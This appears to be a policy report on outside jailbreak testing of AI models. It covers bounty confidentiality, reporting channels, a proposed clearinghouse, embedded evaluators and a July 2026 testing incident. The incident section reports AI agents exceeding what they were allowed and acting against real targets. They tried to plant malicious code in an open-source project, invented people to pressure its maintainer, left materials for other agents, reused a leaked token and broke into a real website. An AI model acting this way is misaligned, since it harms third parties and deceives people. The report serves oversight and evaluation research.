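A government team is small and expert, while a bounty brings in many people with different habits. A bounty can also run all year on whatever version is live, so it covers some of the time that a pre-launch test misses. Its participants get less inside information, so their results better indicate what an ordinary attacker could do. However, they do not replace the experts. UK AISI got answers from Fable 5 within hours, whereas a large public bounty on similar safeguards found very little.

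Bounties add little to the public record because their terms require confidentiality. Anthropic's bounty for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks without the company's consent, even after they are fixed. OpenAI's confidentiality agreement covers all prompts, answers and findings. It isn't clear that participants may warn another company whose model has the same weakness, which is a serious defect because one jailbreak can work on several models.

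After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic opened a channel with looser terms for reporting cyber jailbreaks of that model. Anyone can use it without signing a confidentiality agreement. Researchers can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and they can report the same jailbreak to other companies. Anthropic does not pay for reports, which will discourage some people.

At other companies, people who find jailbreaks may have no useful way to report them. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability programmes they have. Google reasons that fixing jailbreaks requires long-term work across several disciplines, so it relies on the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received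 only an automatic reply.

Both authors work in this field and would benefit from better terms, but their main proposal, an independent clearinghouse, is sensible. It would take reports, grade them by a common standard, tell every affected company and government body at the same time, and publish figures on how long repairs take. FLARE-AI, an early tool that university researchers released in July 2026, already sends AI reports into CERT/CC's process. The tool will help only if the developers respond to the reports it sends them.

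### The July 2026 testing incident

Giving outsiders powerful models with the safeguards off creates its own risks. RUSI (2026), a London defence think tank, worked with 39 experts on a matrix that matches kinds of access to kinds of risk. UK AISI then encountered one of those risks in July 2026.

AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for attack exercises. It ran seven models through them a total of 122 times, with the developers' cyber classifiers switched off and internet access enabled so that the agents could download tools as a human attacker would. In ten runs, agents acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, although most of the actions were part of one long effort by a single agent.

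In the worst case, the agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several people to press its maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. Another agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the exercise, along with accounts and materials that later agents found and used. OpenAI (2026) adds that GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public view. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but in several cases only an alert human prevented it.

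Nobody had jailbroken these models, and the agents never broke out of the machines they ran on. UK AISI had given them internet access. It hadn't told them how they could use it, partly because such instructions hadn't seemed necessary for models with alignment training (training to behave as their developers intend). In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that the exercise had no solution within the rules. But agents also went too far in some runs where they had what they needed, so the faulty prompt doesn't fully explain their behaviour. UK AISI could not say how far the agents understood that their targets were real.

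The incident seems unlikely to have been a stunt to show off the developers' products, though the law firm Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators suspected this. The incident embarrassed UK AISI more than anyone else, and GitHub, which hosts the open-source project, confirmed that some of the activity had broken its rules.

General security monitoring flagged the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began. UK AISI stopped the runs within an hour, ended all related evaluations and cut off its own staff's access to the most capable models. It then announced several lasting changes. Testers must now justify internet access instead of getting it by default, the ranges will have finer network controls, and new monitoring will be able to block an agent during a run. Staff will also check that each task can be solved by the intended route. The institute began auditing its past evaluations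 and said METR would carry out an independent review. The two were still working out the review's scope.

Private testers had similar trouble. On 29 July the security firm Irregular told OpenAI that models in one of its exercises had reached the internet by mistake. The name of a fictional target happened to match a real domain, and a model broke into the real website. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* confirms that unintended internet access led some models to take offensive action in the real world. The firm paused those evaluations.

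OpenAI responded by reviewing its terms for outside testing. The review covers how it approves requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, what isolation and monitoring it expects, and when a test must stop. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

Testing resumed in some form, and by 28 September UK AISI had published its results on how often GPT-6 Astra attacks external software projects, this time with the internet simulated. On 1 October AISI reported on the security changes it had made and acknowledged that work remained. Under the new controls, an agent that can't download its usual tools may look less capable than it is, and one that recognises a simulated internet may behave better than it otherwise would. For jailbreak research, the larger danger is that developers become slower to hand over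 models with safeguards switched off.

### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that called for third-party evaluators to be embedded in AI companies. Anthropic unilaterally committed to embedding them, and the news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to match the commitment.

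Embedded evaluators could improve on a few weeks of access before launch. They could follow a safeguard as it changes, attack the version that customers will get and check whether an old jailbreak has come back. They would also rely on the company even more than the institutes do, since they would work on its premises and probably alongside the people whose work they criticise. Their independence would therefore depend largely on whether they can publish without the company's approval and whether anyone outside the company chooses them.

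Governments have so far done little to compel companies to accept such testing on particular terms. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define the term. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, the Associated Press reported. An auditor might also check only whether a company followed its own procedures, without trying to break its safeguards.
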